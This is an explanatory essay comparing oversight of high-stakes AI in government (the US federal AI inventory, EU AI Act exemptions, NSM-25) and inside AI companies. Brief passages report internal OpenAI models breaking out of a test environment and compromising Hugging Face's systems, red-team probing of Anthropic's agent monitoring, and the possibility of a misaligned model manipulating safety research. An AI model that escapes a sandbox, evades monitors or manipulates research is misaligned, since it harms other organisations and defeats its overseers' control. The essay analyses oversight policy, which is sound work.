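# Why the highest-stakes AI deployments tend to receive the weakest oversight

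## What counts as high stakes and what counts as oversight

Governments and companies use artificial intelligence for tasks ranging from answering questions about housing aid to proposing targets for air strikes. Most rules for these systems rest on the idea that the more harm a system could do, the more closely someone should examine it. Some lawyers and AI researchers think that practice departs from this idea for the highest-stakes systems. Ashley Deeks, a scholar of national security law, wrote in Just Security's *The Double Black Box* that national security decisions are among the most consequential a government can make and often the least transparent, and that AI makes the problem worse. Classification already hides these decisions from outsiders, and an AI system whose workings its users cannot follow also hides part of the reasoning from insiders.

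AI systems that could do the gravest, widest and least reversible harm tend to receive less oversight than systems that could do less harm. Many of these higher-stakes systems are used inside armed forces, intelligence agencies and AI companies, where national-security exemptions, classified procurement, company secrecy and emergency powers keep outsiders from examining them.

With loose definitions, anyone could prove or refute the claim that the highest-stakes AI deployments receive the weakest oversight. Military targeting looks well supervised if an officer's approval of each strike counts as oversight, while a definition limited to published documents would make every secret programme appear to have none.

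### Stakes, likelihood and proportion

Stakes are how grave, widespread and irreversible the harm from a deployment could be, whatever its likelihood. These three criteria come from the UN Guiding Principles Reporting Framework's *Severe Human Rights Impact*, which lists scale (how grave the harm is), scope (how many people it affects) and irremediability (how hard it is to restore those people to their previous position). Any one of them can make an impact severe, so a system that could get one person wrongly killed has high stakes even if it could harm no one else.

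The three parts cannot be combined into a single score. Nobody has a formula for ranking a system that might delay payments to two million families against one that might kill twenty people. The claim can therefore be tested mainly where any sensible weighting of the parts gives the same ranking, which covers the cases people argue about.

Likelihood is separate from stakes, though much of the law combines them. The European Commission's *Article 3*, the definitions page of the EU's AI Act, defines "risk" as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. That is a reasonable way to set priorities, but it can hide what kind of check a system needs. Suppose one system fails once in 100 uses and each failure costs $100, while another fails once in a billion uses and each failure costs $1 billion. The expected loss is $1 per use in both cases. An auditor who checks 300 random records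 from the first system has about a 95% chance of finding at least one failure (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). To be equally confident that the second system fails no more than once in a billion uses, the auditor would need about three billion uses without a failure. If the estimated failure rate were too low, the auditor would find out from a $1 billion failure.

Aircraft regulators have long set stricter safety requirements for failures with worse consequences. *AC 25.1309-1B*, guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) on proving that aircraft systems are safe, allows a minor failure that slightly raises the crew's workload to occur as often as about once in a thousand flight hours. A catastrophic failure, which kills several people, must be rarer than about once in a billion flight hours. The manufacturer must also show that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, and the FAA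 generally does not accept a probability calculation alone as proof. Engineers therefore also examine the design for backups and for barriers that stop one fault from spreading.

Sampling, complaint counts and appeals are suited to frequent small errors, because someone can find the error afterwards and repair most of the damage. If a system could cause a catastrophe, someone needs to examine its design, its limits and how to shut it down before it is switched on. Some AI systems need both kinds of oversight. A targeting system, for example, could make mistakes often, and each one could be permanent.

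Scrutiny is proportionate when its depth rises with the stakes. A clear example is the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which sorts government decision systems into four levels, from those whose effects are typically reversible and brief to those whose effects are typically irreversible and perpetual. As of 2024, a system at the lowest level needed no expert review or special approval, while one at the highest level needed review by at least two experts and approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of cabinet ministers.

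In the United States, the comparable rules come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets management policy for federal agencies. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum to agency heads, calls for safeguards proportionate to the anticipated risk. It applies a set of minimum safeguards only to "high-impact AI", meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect matters such as people's rights or safety.

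The claim is that the most dangerous systems get less oversight than milder ones. This is stronger than saying they get less than their risks warrant, because a system could get more scrutiny than any chatbot and still get too little for its risks.

### Oversight and the four powers

Oversight is scrutiny by someone who does not answer to the people running the system. The overseer's powers matter as much as this independence. Four powers determine how strong the oversight is: the power to know that a system exists, to see how it works and is used, to judge it by a standard, and to stop or change it.

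The list adapts a definition from public administration. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, described accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain its conduct to a forum, such as a parliament or a court. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The list changes this definition in two ways to fit secret and dangerous systems. It adds prior approval, because Bovens treated accountability as retrospective and oversight of a possible catastrophe has to start earlier. It also lists the power to know separately, because a forum cannot question an actor about something it has never heard of. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, found this problem in the rules for AI companies, where regulators need information to conduct oversight but could only compel companies to disclose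 it through oversight.

One body rarely holds all four powers. Bovens pointed out that ombudsmen and audit offices can expose waste and suggest improvements but usually cannot enforce them, and that parliaments supply the pressure. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, works this way. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), written at the request of members of Congress, examined how agencies buy AI and advised them to collect and apply the lessons. If the agencies ignore the advice, it is up to Congress to act.

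Independence separates oversight from internal management. OMB requires an "independent reviewer" for each high-impact system, meaning someone in the same agency who took no part in developing it. This reviewer can catch a great deal but works for the agency head who wants the system running, and *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) adds that auditors based inside an agency may share the blind spots of the teams they review. Independence comes in degrees. OMB is outside the agencies but serves the same president. Inspectors general work inside departments but also report to Congress. Outside evaluators of AI companies often need the company's permission to see anything, which *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) treats as an unsolved problem. A practical test is whether the people running the system can remove the reviewer or cut off the reviewer's access.

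A human operator who approves each output is part of the process that an overseer has to examine, not an overseer, although official documents often call this approval "human oversight". The operator takes orders from the people running the system and sees one recommendation at a time, usually without knowing how often the recommendations are wrong. Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that critics at a Washington hearing in September 2026 doubted people could even keep up with AI targeting. An operator with plenty of time would still be part of the process under review. Civilian rules already tend to treat operators this way. OMB lets an agency class a use as high-impact whether or not a human supervises the decision, and under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*,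 departments keep their duties when an officer makes the final decision.

Publicity is not oversight either. A web page listing an agency's AI systems lets readers know about them but do little else. Bovens objected to treating transparency as accountability for the same reason, because publishing information does not oblige any particular body to scrutinise it.

Oversight can take the form of public scrutiny, whose findings anyone can read, or closed scrutiny by authorised outsiders who must keep what they see secret. A secret system may receive a great deal of closed scrutiny and no public scrutiny. Congressional intelligence committees are the familiar example of closed scrutiny. For industry, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a similar arrangement, in which third parties check a company's safety claims using "deep, secure access to non-public information".

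This makes closed scrutiny hard to measure, because neither public silence nor the existence of a committee shows whether anyone looked. Deeks counts Congress, the courts, inspectors general and government lawyers among the bodies that check secret policy, but reports that thin staffing, limited expertise and politics hamper Congress and that judges largely defer to the executive.

### Three systems compared

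Three examples of AI deployments are a chatbot at a civilian agency that handles benefit claims, an AI system that proposes military targets, and an unreleased model doing research inside the company that built it.

The chatbot's mistakes could reach many people, but the agency can usually repair them by paying what it owes. The targeting system's mistakes could kill. The research model is harder to classify. Kwon and Casper note that companies often run internal models with fewer safeguards and wider permissions than the versions they sell, including permission to start training other models. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) raises the possibility that a compromised model, or one pursuing aims its developers never intended, could manipulate safety research. Part of this is conjecture, but in 2026 internal models at OpenAI did break out of a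 test environment and compromise the production systems of another company, Hugging Face.

**Knowing.** OMB makes civilian agencies publish a list of their AI uses every year, so anyone can find the chatbot. It exempts the intelligence agencies and the Defense Department (also called the Department of War). Outsiders learn of some military systems because the department advertises them, but they cannot tell what it leaves out. For example, an announcement carried by Soldier Systems Daily (2026) says the department's Super Intelligence Office supports the Maven Smart System, software associated with AI-assisted targeting. As for the research model, Kwon and Casper conclude that regulators cannot reliably find out for themselves which internal systems a company has.

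**Seeing.** Anyone can type a question into the chatbot, and GAO can ask the agency for its records. Only people with security clearances can examine the targeting system, and it goes unexamined unless they use that access. *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) lists questions legislators should ask defence officials about AI in targeting and the protections against civilian harm.

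Outsiders have seen inside AI companies only by invitation. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the evaluation group METR placed one staff member at Anthropic for three weeks in March 2026 to attack part of the company's system for monitoring its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. After the Hugging Face incident, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI but could not query the model involved.

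The rules for the chatbot depend on what it does. If it only points people to web pages, the Canadian government's directive doesn't cover it, and *Risk levels*, a summary of the EU's AI Act by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, lists customer-service chatbots among the uses that face few or no rules. If it decides who gets a benefit, OMB presumes that it is high-impact, and the agency must test it and offer human review and appeals where appropriate. OMB also presumes that AI is high-impact when it guides attacks that could seriously injure people. But the memorandum excludes AI in national security systems, so the targeting system falls under the law of war and the Defense Department's own directives. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* finds little consensus on how outsiders should assess systems like the research model or what should follow from the results.

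Overseers differ in their power to stop the use of an AI system. An agency must stop using a high-impact chatbot that lacks the minimum safeguards, although its chief AI officer can waive them after a written assessment and must report the waiver to OMB. Congress can restrict a targeting system by statute or refuse to pay for it. Senators had begun to act by July 2026, when Wilbanks and Chappell (2026) judged in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* that important gaps remained. Evaluators at an AI company cannot halt anything. Charnock and colleagues want them to take serious concerns to the board, and then to a government body if the company does not resolve them.

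The two high-stakes systems differ so much that a single statement about "weak oversight" describes both badly. Congress could in principle exercise all four powers over the targeting system in private, arguably with more force than anyone applies to the chatbot. The research model has had short visits, made with its developer's permission.

### Three versions of the claim

The claim can mean at least three things, and different evidence would sink each.

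- **(a) Oversight falls steadily as stakes rise.** A finding that systems of middling stakes, such as those that decide benefits, regularly get more oversight than trivial ones would refute this.
- **(b) Oversight rises with stakes and then drops at the top.** A finding that the most dangerous systems get at least as much oversight as the middling ones, counting public and closed scrutiny together, would refute this.
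- **(c) Only public scrutiny drops at the top, while closed scrutiny holds up or grows.** A finding that authorised outsiders lack, or do not use, the four powers over the most dangerous systems would refute this.

Critics usually have (b) in mind. Just Security's *National Security Carve-Outs Undermine AI Regulations*, an article from the Biden years, called federal policy "two-tiered" because it set baseline rules for most government AI and largely excused the national security agencies. That is accurate about the civilian rules, but an exemption from them is compatible with (c) if some other body is watching. Defenders of secret programmes tend to rely on (c), which is the hardest version to check because the evidence for it is mostly secret. A statute that allows a committee to inspect a programme is weak evidence that the committee has done so. Better evidence would be a case in which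 closed overseers found a fault and forced a change.

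## Testing the claim against public records of government AI

The US federal AI inventory is the one large public dataset that records both the stakes of government AI systems and their safeguards. Agencies write the entries about their own systems, and OMB combines them into one file. The 2025 edition, which OMB published in April 2026, has 3,611 entries, ranging from NASA research tools to face recognition at the FBI.

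### What agencies must report

OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) told agencies to list every AI use they were developing, piloting or running, or had recently retired, whether they had built or bought the system. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies were exempt, and other agencies could leave out national security systems and most basic and applied research. Agencies reported everyday commercial tools, such as software that summarises long documents, on a separate form without details of each use. They could also withhold an entry from the public on legal grounds, but not to avoid embarrassment.

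How much an agency has to disclose about a system depends on whether the agency calls it high-impact. In memorandum M-25-21, which defines the term, OMB lists 15 kinds of use that it presumes to be high-impact, including diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects and assessing foreigners who want to enter the country. An official can rebut the presumption in writing by finding that the AI's output is not a "principal basis" for any significant decision.

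For a high-impact use, the agency must test the system before deployment, assess its likely effects, have that assessment independently reviewed, and monitor how the system performs. It must also train the operators and, where practicable or appropriate, provide a fail-safe, a way to appeal and a way to give feedback. The memorandum, dated 3 April 2025, gave agencies 365 days to document these measures and required them to stop using any system that did not meet the requirements by then. Small, temporary pilots are exempt. Agencies can waive a safeguard only if applying it would increase the danger or seriously obstruct critical work.

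The Defense Department must apply these safeguards to high-impact AI outside national security systems, though it does not have to list that AI in the inventory. The intelligence agencies are exempt from both duties.

### The figures

AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a dataset rebuilt from OMB's file, lists 445 high-impact uses. Another 110 are in a separate category, "presumed high-impact, but not high-impact", for systems that agencies decided did not meet the definition. Das, Vashistha and colleagues (2026), in *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories*, worked from the same file and also found 3,611 entries, 110 of them in that category.

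For the 445 high-impact uses, AI Analytics tallied the agencies' answers about each safeguard:

| Safeguard | Done | In progress | Not applicable | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | 45 | 82 | – | 318 |
| Impact assessment | 37 | 91 | – | 317 |
| Independent review | 37 | 90 | – | 318 |
| Ongoing monitoring | 40 | 87 | – | 318 |
| Operator training | 45 | 82 | – | 318 |
| Fail-safe | 37 | 81 | 10 | 317 |
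| Appeal process | 16 | 78 | 34 | 317 |
| Public consultation | 47 | 81 | – | 317 |

About 71% of the entries leave every row blank. There are few appeal processes partly because the law precludes some appeals. For example, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) used a tool called Hurricane Score to rate how likely a person was to abscond during an immigration case. Das and colleagues found that in 2024 ICE reported an established process for contesting the tool's results, but in 2025 it answered that the law precluded an appeal.

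Reports disagree about how fast federal AI use is growing because they start from different totals for 2024. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* started from 1,757 uses and calculated growth of 105%. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reported 69%, which is consistent with the 2,133 entries in OMB's 2024 file. The lower rate is probably more accurate, since 1,757 seems to be an early count. Government Executive also reports 56 agencies, while Brookings reports 41, perhaps because some agencies filed a return without listing any individual uses.

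Neither rate reflects adoption alone. NASA's entries rose from 18 to 425, which accounts for more than a quarter of the total increase since the 2,133 count. A NASA spokeswoman attributed the jump to changes in reporting, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*.

### What a blank means

The 71% figure overstates the government's failings, because OMB's instructions required answers about safeguards only for high-impact systems that agencies had fully deployed. Das and colleagues found that agencies left the question about potential impacts blank for 102 deployed high-impact uses, or 44.9% of them. That implies about 227 deployed uses, so agencies did not have to answer for nearly half of the 445 uses.

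Most of these blanks also came from the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals and pays benefits for former service members. VA left the question blank for 94 deployed systems. Around the April deadline, it posted a new version of its inventory. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that VA filled in the safeguard fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses and moved four others out of deployment. Those 94 systems match the 94 blanks in OMB's file.

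The share of systems with a finished impact assessment depends heavily on these details. The 37 systems with one make up 8% of all 445 high-impact uses, or 16% of the roughly 227 deployed uses. VA told FedScoop that it had complied with OMB's requirements, and if that is true of all 90 systems, the share is about 127 out of 223, or 57%. These are estimates, because a few agencies seem to have answered for systems they had not yet deployed, but the uncertainty about VA affects the result most.

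A blank can mean that nobody did the work, that somebody did it but didn't report it, or that an update was coming. Das and colleagues found that agencies' reporting habits explained most of the changes between 2024 and 2025. For nearly all its 2024 entries, VA stated whether the system used personal information. In 2025, it left that question blank for all 159 entries that required an answer. The Justice Department did the reverse. Neither department is likely to have changed its systems that much in a year.

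The answers marked "in progress" are better evidence than the blanks. Agencies gave a status for 128 impact assessments and reported that 91 were unfinished. Some of the systems with unfinished assessments were already in use. An agency has little reason to say falsely that it is behind, whereas "done" could mean anything from a thorough study to a form that nobody read.

### The April 2026 deadline

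FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done by 3 April 2026. The Labor Department said it had paused or discontinued any use that did not meet the standards. NASA said its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, although its inventory showed that the independent review was unfinished. The State Department retired a high-impact pilot.

Other agencies reclassified systems as not high-impact. The Energy Department did this for two deployed Microsoft Copilot tools at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) did it for a records-management system. These decisions may well be right, since it seems odd to group an office assistant with systems that identify suspects. However, each change removed the duty to report safeguards.

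Agencies had begun relabelling systems before the deadline. Das and colleagues matched 272 systems across the 2024 and 2025 inventories, all of which agencies had put in the Biden administration's equivalent categories in 2024. By 2025, 44 of them were no longer in the top category. Agencies had moved 28 of these straight to "not high-impact", a change the inventory doesn't require them to explain, and they gave no explanation for 18 of the 28. One of the 44, a Justice Department tool called LexisNexis Accurint, had the same description of its outputs in both years.

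Agencies hardly used waivers, perhaps because they could more easily change a tool's label to "not high-impact". A waiver needs a written risk assessment, annual renewal and a public summary. FedScoop found only one waiver, for a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that the Energy Department had labelled not high-impact anyway.

When FedScoop published its findings, the departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Transportation, Commerce, and Health and Human Services had not posted updates. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes ICE and Customs and Border Protection, had been through a partial shutdown of more than 50 days. It posted its revision in July. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) found that the department had generally filled in the missing safeguard fields, but that some of the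 other changes were hard to understand:

- Customs and Border Protection downgraded an identity app for travellers, gave no reason, and erased the safeguard answers it had already supplied.
- ICE moved a licence-plate tracking tool back to "pilot", although the tool had been operational since September 2025, and deleted its safeguard fields.
- ICE listed a translation tool for immigration interviews as deployed since June 2025. The January inventory had it in development.
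- ICE retired Hurricane Score, which it had used since 2019.

For three months, then, the public could not tell whether DHS had met the deadline or should have been switching systems off.

### Mobile Fortify and the FBI's tools

Immigration agents use an app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people and compare their faces or fingerprints with government records. A wrong match could help get someone detained. ICE and Customs and Border Protection began using the app in May 2025. The news site 404 Media revealed it before DHS listed it in its AI inventory in January 2026, where both agencies labelled it high-impact.

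By then agents had been using the app for about eight months. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) reports that ICE was still working on the impact assessment, had not yet identified the app's potential effects or finished its monitoring plans, and had no fail-safe or appeal process. ICE had not missed OMB's deadline, which was still more than two months away. But in April, after the deadline had passed, FedScoop described the app as still in use, and DHS had not yet published evidence that the missing safeguards existed.

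The inventory disclosed the app to the public, though late, and OMB's memorandum supplied a standard for judging it. Neither let outsiders see how often the app makes mistakes. The memorandum leaves the decision to stop the app to the agency that runs it.

DHS also used the "principal basis" test to keep other enforcement tools out of the high-impact category. Its January inventory listed 46 active uses that it presumed to be high-impact and then determined were not. One was ELITE, a Palantir tool that helps deportation officers extract information from criminal records and warrants. DHS said ELITE outputs only address data and is not a principal basis for any significant decision. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that the test is hard to apply because AI usually informs a person who then decides. She said it would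 be easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all.

The FBI listed 19 uses of AI in 2024 and 50 in 2025. Nine of the 50 were deployed, high-impact law enforcement tools, and MeriTalk reported before the deadline that none of the nine had a completed impact assessment. Their fail-safes and monitoring were also unfinished. According to Biometric Update's *FBI’s AI, biometrics boom is accelerating, but paperwork isn’t keeping up*, all but one of these tools appear to run on vendors' platforms, often under generic labels that omit the vendor's name. In a 2024 audit by the Justice Department's inspector general, the FBI itself cited vendors' lack of transparency as a barrier to adopting AI.

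The FBI defends its use of face recognition on the grounds that the technology produces a ranked list of candidates, which FBI policy treats as investigative leads and not as probable cause. An agent therefore needs other evidence before making an arrest, but the list still affects whom the agent investigates. The FBI labelled its tools high-impact despite this limit, while DHS cited the "leads only" rule as a reason for declaring one of its own matching tools not high-impact.

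In August 2026 an FBI official said some newly approved AI uses would count as high-impact. A spokesperson told FedScoop that new approvals would appear in the next annual inventory, so the public may not learn what these tools do until months after the FBI starts using them.

### Veterans Affairs, Justice and Homeland Security

VA (215), Justice (114) and DHS (55) account for 384 of the 445 high-impact uses. VA's systems are largely medical or administrative, while many at Justice and DHS help officers decide whom to investigate, search or detain. These three departments are therefore a natural place to check whether oversight is weaker where the state uses force.

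OMB's file allows only a rough comparison. Das and colleagues found that VA left the operator-training question blank for every deployed high-impact entry, and that Justice answered "in progress" every time. Most of the "established" answers came from DHS and the Social Security Administration. So in April, DHS looked better than VA on operator training, despite Mobile Fortify. Within weeks, VA's update put it ahead of DHS, which had largely caught up by July.

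Justice gave the least informative answers of the three. In many entries, it gave the same sentence for every safeguard, that the "case owner" had relied on the department's AI governance practices. For all 32 of its uses in the "presumed, but not" category, it repeated a single sentence restating OMB's definition. Justice's safeguards may be as good as anyone's, but these answers don't provide enough information to tell.

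There is little evidence that hospitals comply and police forces do not. The Departments of Transportation, Commerce, and Health and Human Services also missed the April update, and they are not mainly law enforcement bodies. It is also not obvious that a wrongful arrest is worse than a missed cancer.

VA's completed inventory fields don't prove good practice either. As GAO officials told Military Times, "Show me, don't just tell me." *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use*, which VA's inspector general published in June 2026, found limited coordination when it looked at patient safety programmes. U.S. Medicine reported that a VA official told the inspectors people had read the government's guidance as an instruction to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". The inventory alone would not have revealed this.

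### Medical devices and aircraft

This evidence contradicts the strongest version of the claim, that oversight falls steadily as stakes rise. OMB's memorandum requires none of these safeguards for the roughly 3,000 uses in the inventory that are neither high-impact nor presumed to be. The record for high-impact systems is patchy, but agencies must at least test them, and some have.

Medical devices are a better counterexample because the reviewer is independent. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts devices into three classes by risk. Most devices in the lowest class can be sold without FDA review, while those in the highest class generally need approval backed by clinical evidence. Many AI devices fall in between, and their makers usually have to show only that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. This check is weaker, but the FDA can still refuse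 clearance. Some of VA's high-impact uses are clinical tools, including AI that helps review colonoscopies. These tools generally need FDA clearance before a hospital can buy them, so someone outside VA may have examined the product even when VA's inventory entry has a blank.

The FAA sets stricter limits on the worst failures and enforces them through certification, which a manufacturer needs before an airliner can carry passengers. NASA told FedScoop that strict safety standards for human spaceflight are one reason most of its AI remains in research. The NASA example is weaker evidence of oversight because the agency largely sets those standards itself, but it does show that high stakes can make an operator more cautious.

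### The systems that are missing

Critics usually make the narrower claim that oversight rises with the stakes but then drops for the highest-stakes systems. The inventory can't settle this because it leaves out most of those systems, both the national security systems that OMB exempts and the AI that companies use only for their own research.

A missing entry hides more than a blank field, because someone who sees a blank beside Mobile Fortify at least knows the app exists and can ask ICE about it. Statistical methods can sometimes correct for missing data when the gaps are random or follow a pattern in the remaining data. But here the systems are missing because of their national security purpose, which often goes with high stakes. Extending a trend from VA's chatbots and the FBI's face recognition to military targeting would wrongly assume that the same rules apply to all of them.

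National security AI may be subject to rules even though it is absent from the inventory. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) examined 684 federal documents on AI governance and compared their coverage of each sector with experts' ratings of its vulnerability. National security was among the better-covered sectors, while finance and healthcare had less coverage despite relatively high vulnerability. But counting documents cannot show whether anyone outside the armed forces or the intelligence agencies has checked that these organizations follow the rules.

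## Laws that exempt national security uses of AI

Most laws that exempt national security AI do so based on what the system is used for. Suppose a company sells the same image-recognition program to a police force, which searches recorded video for suspects, and to an army, which searches drone footage for enemy vehicles. The program would have most of the same weaknesses in both uses. Under the European Union's AI Act, the police would be using a high-risk system, while the army's use would fall outside the Act.

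In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget's civilian AI rules do not cover "national security systems". Federal law defines these mainly by function, such as intelligence work, the command of military forces and equipment that forms part of a weapon, so ordinary payroll software at the Pentagon does not qualify. Classifying systems by purpose is a problem because a system's purpose can change after an inspection, and the customer will usually know before any regulator does.

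Exemptions also differ in which rules still apply to the exempt systems. Some place them under separate rules, written for secret work and applied by people with security clearances, while others leave them subject only to older laws that never mention AI.

### Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act

The AI Act bans a few uses of AI and imposes duties on "high-risk" ones, including many in policing, employment and education. Article 2(3) exempts AI systems "where and in so far" as any public body or private company sells or uses them "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024) examines this exemption in detail.

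The national security exemption in the EU AI Act covers the Act's bans as well as its requirements for high-risk systems. For example, the Act bans building face-recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping photographs from the internet. An intelligence agency that built one purely for national security would not break the Act, though it might break data protection law.

"Exclusively" keeps a supplier from escaping the Act just because one of its customers is an army. "In so far" splits a single system by use, so that part of its life can fall under the Act and part outside. The EU AI Act's *Recital 24*, a passage of the preamble that guides courts but does not bind them by itself, works through the main cases:

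| Situation | Under the Act | Outside the Act |
|---|---|---|
| A company builds a system only for an army | Nothing | The product and the army's use |
| Police start using an army's system, even temporarily | The police use | The army's use |
| A company sells one system for both military and police work | The product and the police use | The army's use |
| An army buys a civilian system, with or without changes | The civilian product and its civilian uses | The army's use |

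When police start using a military system, they must make it comply with the Act. That could be hard, because they would need evidence about how the developer trained and tested the system, which the Act did not require the developer to produce.

The last row probably matters most, because armed forces increasingly buy general-purpose models that companies first built for civilians. A European regulator could know such a model well and still have no authority under the Act over how an army uses it.

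Verfassungsblog concludes that companies supplying both civilian and military markets will have to build at least two systems, one that complies and one that does not. Recital 24 doesn't require this, since a single compliant product could serve both markets. A supplier would need a second version only if compliance interfered with military use. The article argues more persuasively that few companies will find it profitable to build products solely for national security, which would limit how often the exemption covers a whole product. That argument is weaker for companies that sell mostly to armed forces.

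In practice, the supplier and the agency are the first to decide whether a system is exclusively for national security and therefore exempt from the EU AI Act. The European Commission and national authorities are supposed to hold them to a strict reading of the exemption, and the EU's Court of Justice can overrule all of them if a case reaches it. National authorities may well read the exemption differently. Nobody has to register an exempt system under the Act.

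### National security and public security

The exemption may be wider than EU case law allows. In *La Quadrature du Net*, a 2020 case about governments ordering telecoms companies to keep customers' data, the Court held that the national security exception covered only what the state did by itself. EU law still applied when a government placed obligations on private companies in a field covered by EU law. Article 2(3) of the AI Act drops this distinction by exempting every type of entity. Verfassungsblog argues that the Court's rulings form part of the EU's primary law and so override the Act. Member states had already proposed almost the same wording for a privacy regulation in 2021.

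This argument is serious, but the Court could reject it. The governments in the 2020 case wanted to avoid a privacy law that already regulated telecoms companies. The EU's own legislators, however, chose to leave certain suppliers out of the AI Act, and it isn't obvious that the treaties oblige them to regulate every company that sells AI to an army.

The boundary between national and public security may cause more trouble day to day, because police work to protect public security stays under the Act. The Court describes national security as protecting the essential functions of the state and the fundamental interests of society, including against terrorism. EU law describes public security in similar terms, as a response to a genuine and serious threat to one of society's fundamental interests. The Court distinguishes the two by the gravity and circumstances of the threat. A national security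 threat is severe and either present or foreseeable, while public security deals with the general and permanent risk of disturbances and serious crime.

A program that flags possible terrorists could be doing national security work while agents pursue a particular plot, and police work a month later. Before the first sale, its supplier has to decide whether to comply with the law, when nobody knows which threats will come up. Intelligence agencies and police forces also work together, sometimes on the same data. Civil society groups fear that governments will stretch the definition of national security to cover border control. Verfassungsblog cites the scandal over Pegasus, a spyware program for phones, in which governments invoked national security to avoid EU oversight.

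Other laws still apply to an exempt system. EU data protection law also excludes national security, but the Court's narrower reading of that exclusion still applies. If an agency's AI uses personal data that an internet provider or a police force first collected, data protection law and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights can apply. The European Convention on Human Rights has no general national security exclusion. These laws can restrain an agency and give victims a legal claim, but they don't require anyone to test a targeting system before an army uses it.

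Recital 24 of the EU AI Act justifies the exemption on the grounds that international law is the better framework for lethal force and that national security is each member state's own responsibility. Neither reason creates rules to replace the Act's. The exemption in Article 2(3) applies whether or not a country has its own rules for military AI.

The exemption saves security agencies less work now than it will later, because many of the high-risk duties have been postponed. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reported that Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which took effect on 27 July 2026, made this change. Stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for law enforcement, now have until 2 December 2027. AI built into regulated products has until 2 August 2028, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, which says the delay was partly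 to give companies time to obtain the technical standards they need. Until the end of 2027, the main practical difference between an exempt agency and a police force is that the bans apply to the police force but not to the agency.

### The Council of Europe convention and other countries

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted a Framework Convention on AI in 2024. The convention lets a country exempt activities that protect its national security interests, on the understanding that they still comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect democratic institutions. It does not cover national defence.

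The national security clause is weaker than a full exemption because a government that uses it also accepts that its other obligations continue. Verfassungsblog still considers the clause hard to justify, since the Council's own human rights convention covers national security. The clause's reminder of those other obligations also adds little, because countries already had them.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, excludes AI developed and used solely for national defence or national security. "Solely" works much like the EU's "exclusively". Unlike in the EU, a presidential decree specifies which systems qualify, so the executive defines the limits of its own exemption. But suppliers can tell more easily from a decree whether their systems are exempt than from a court's distinction between kinds of threat.

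National security exemptions remove little oversight where the general law is weak. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) examined the rules for general-purpose AI in the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions that have no leading AI developer of their own. Only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction had a binding duty for model developers to evaluate their models, and almost every public body that tests models lacked the power to act on the results. In most of these places, exempting military users from rules on general-purpose models would therefore free them from few binding duties.

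### The American framework of October 2024

The United States created separate rules for national security AI. On 24 October 2024, President Biden issued National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), which Covington's *White House Issues National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) traces to an executive order from the year before. The rules were in an accompanying document, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024). Apart from a few activities such as basic research, the framework placed all federal AI under either its own rules or OMB's civilian rules, and it left autonomous weapons to an existing Pentagon directive.

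The framework prohibited nine kinds of AI use. Agencies could not track people solely because they exercised their constitutional rights, infer someone's religion or ethnicity from biometric data alone, or let AI make the final decision on an asylum claim. They could not use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and oversight by trained staff. They also had to keep a human involved in actions critical to a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The bans on suppressing speech and on discrimination added less, because they covered only conduct that was already unlawful.

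Below the bans came high-impact uses, where the AI's output was a principal basis for a decision that could create significant risks to matters such as national security, human rights or safety. The framework listed seven activities that agencies had to presume were high-impact, including:

- tracking people in real time by biometrics alone, for military or police action
- labelling someone a suspected terrorist
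- designing or handling dangerous biological, chemical or nuclear materials
- deploying malicious software that could spread by itself or damage critical infrastructure

The framework's list of high-impact uses did not include selecting military targets. Its entries on biometric tracking and on labeling people as terrorists would have covered some targeting systems. Others, such as software that proposes buildings to bomb, would have been covered only if the agency itself decided that the general definition applied. The framework also adopted OMB's list of high-impact civilian uses, but only for activities that took place inside the United States, affected "U.S. persons" or concerned immigration, so it protected people abroad the least.

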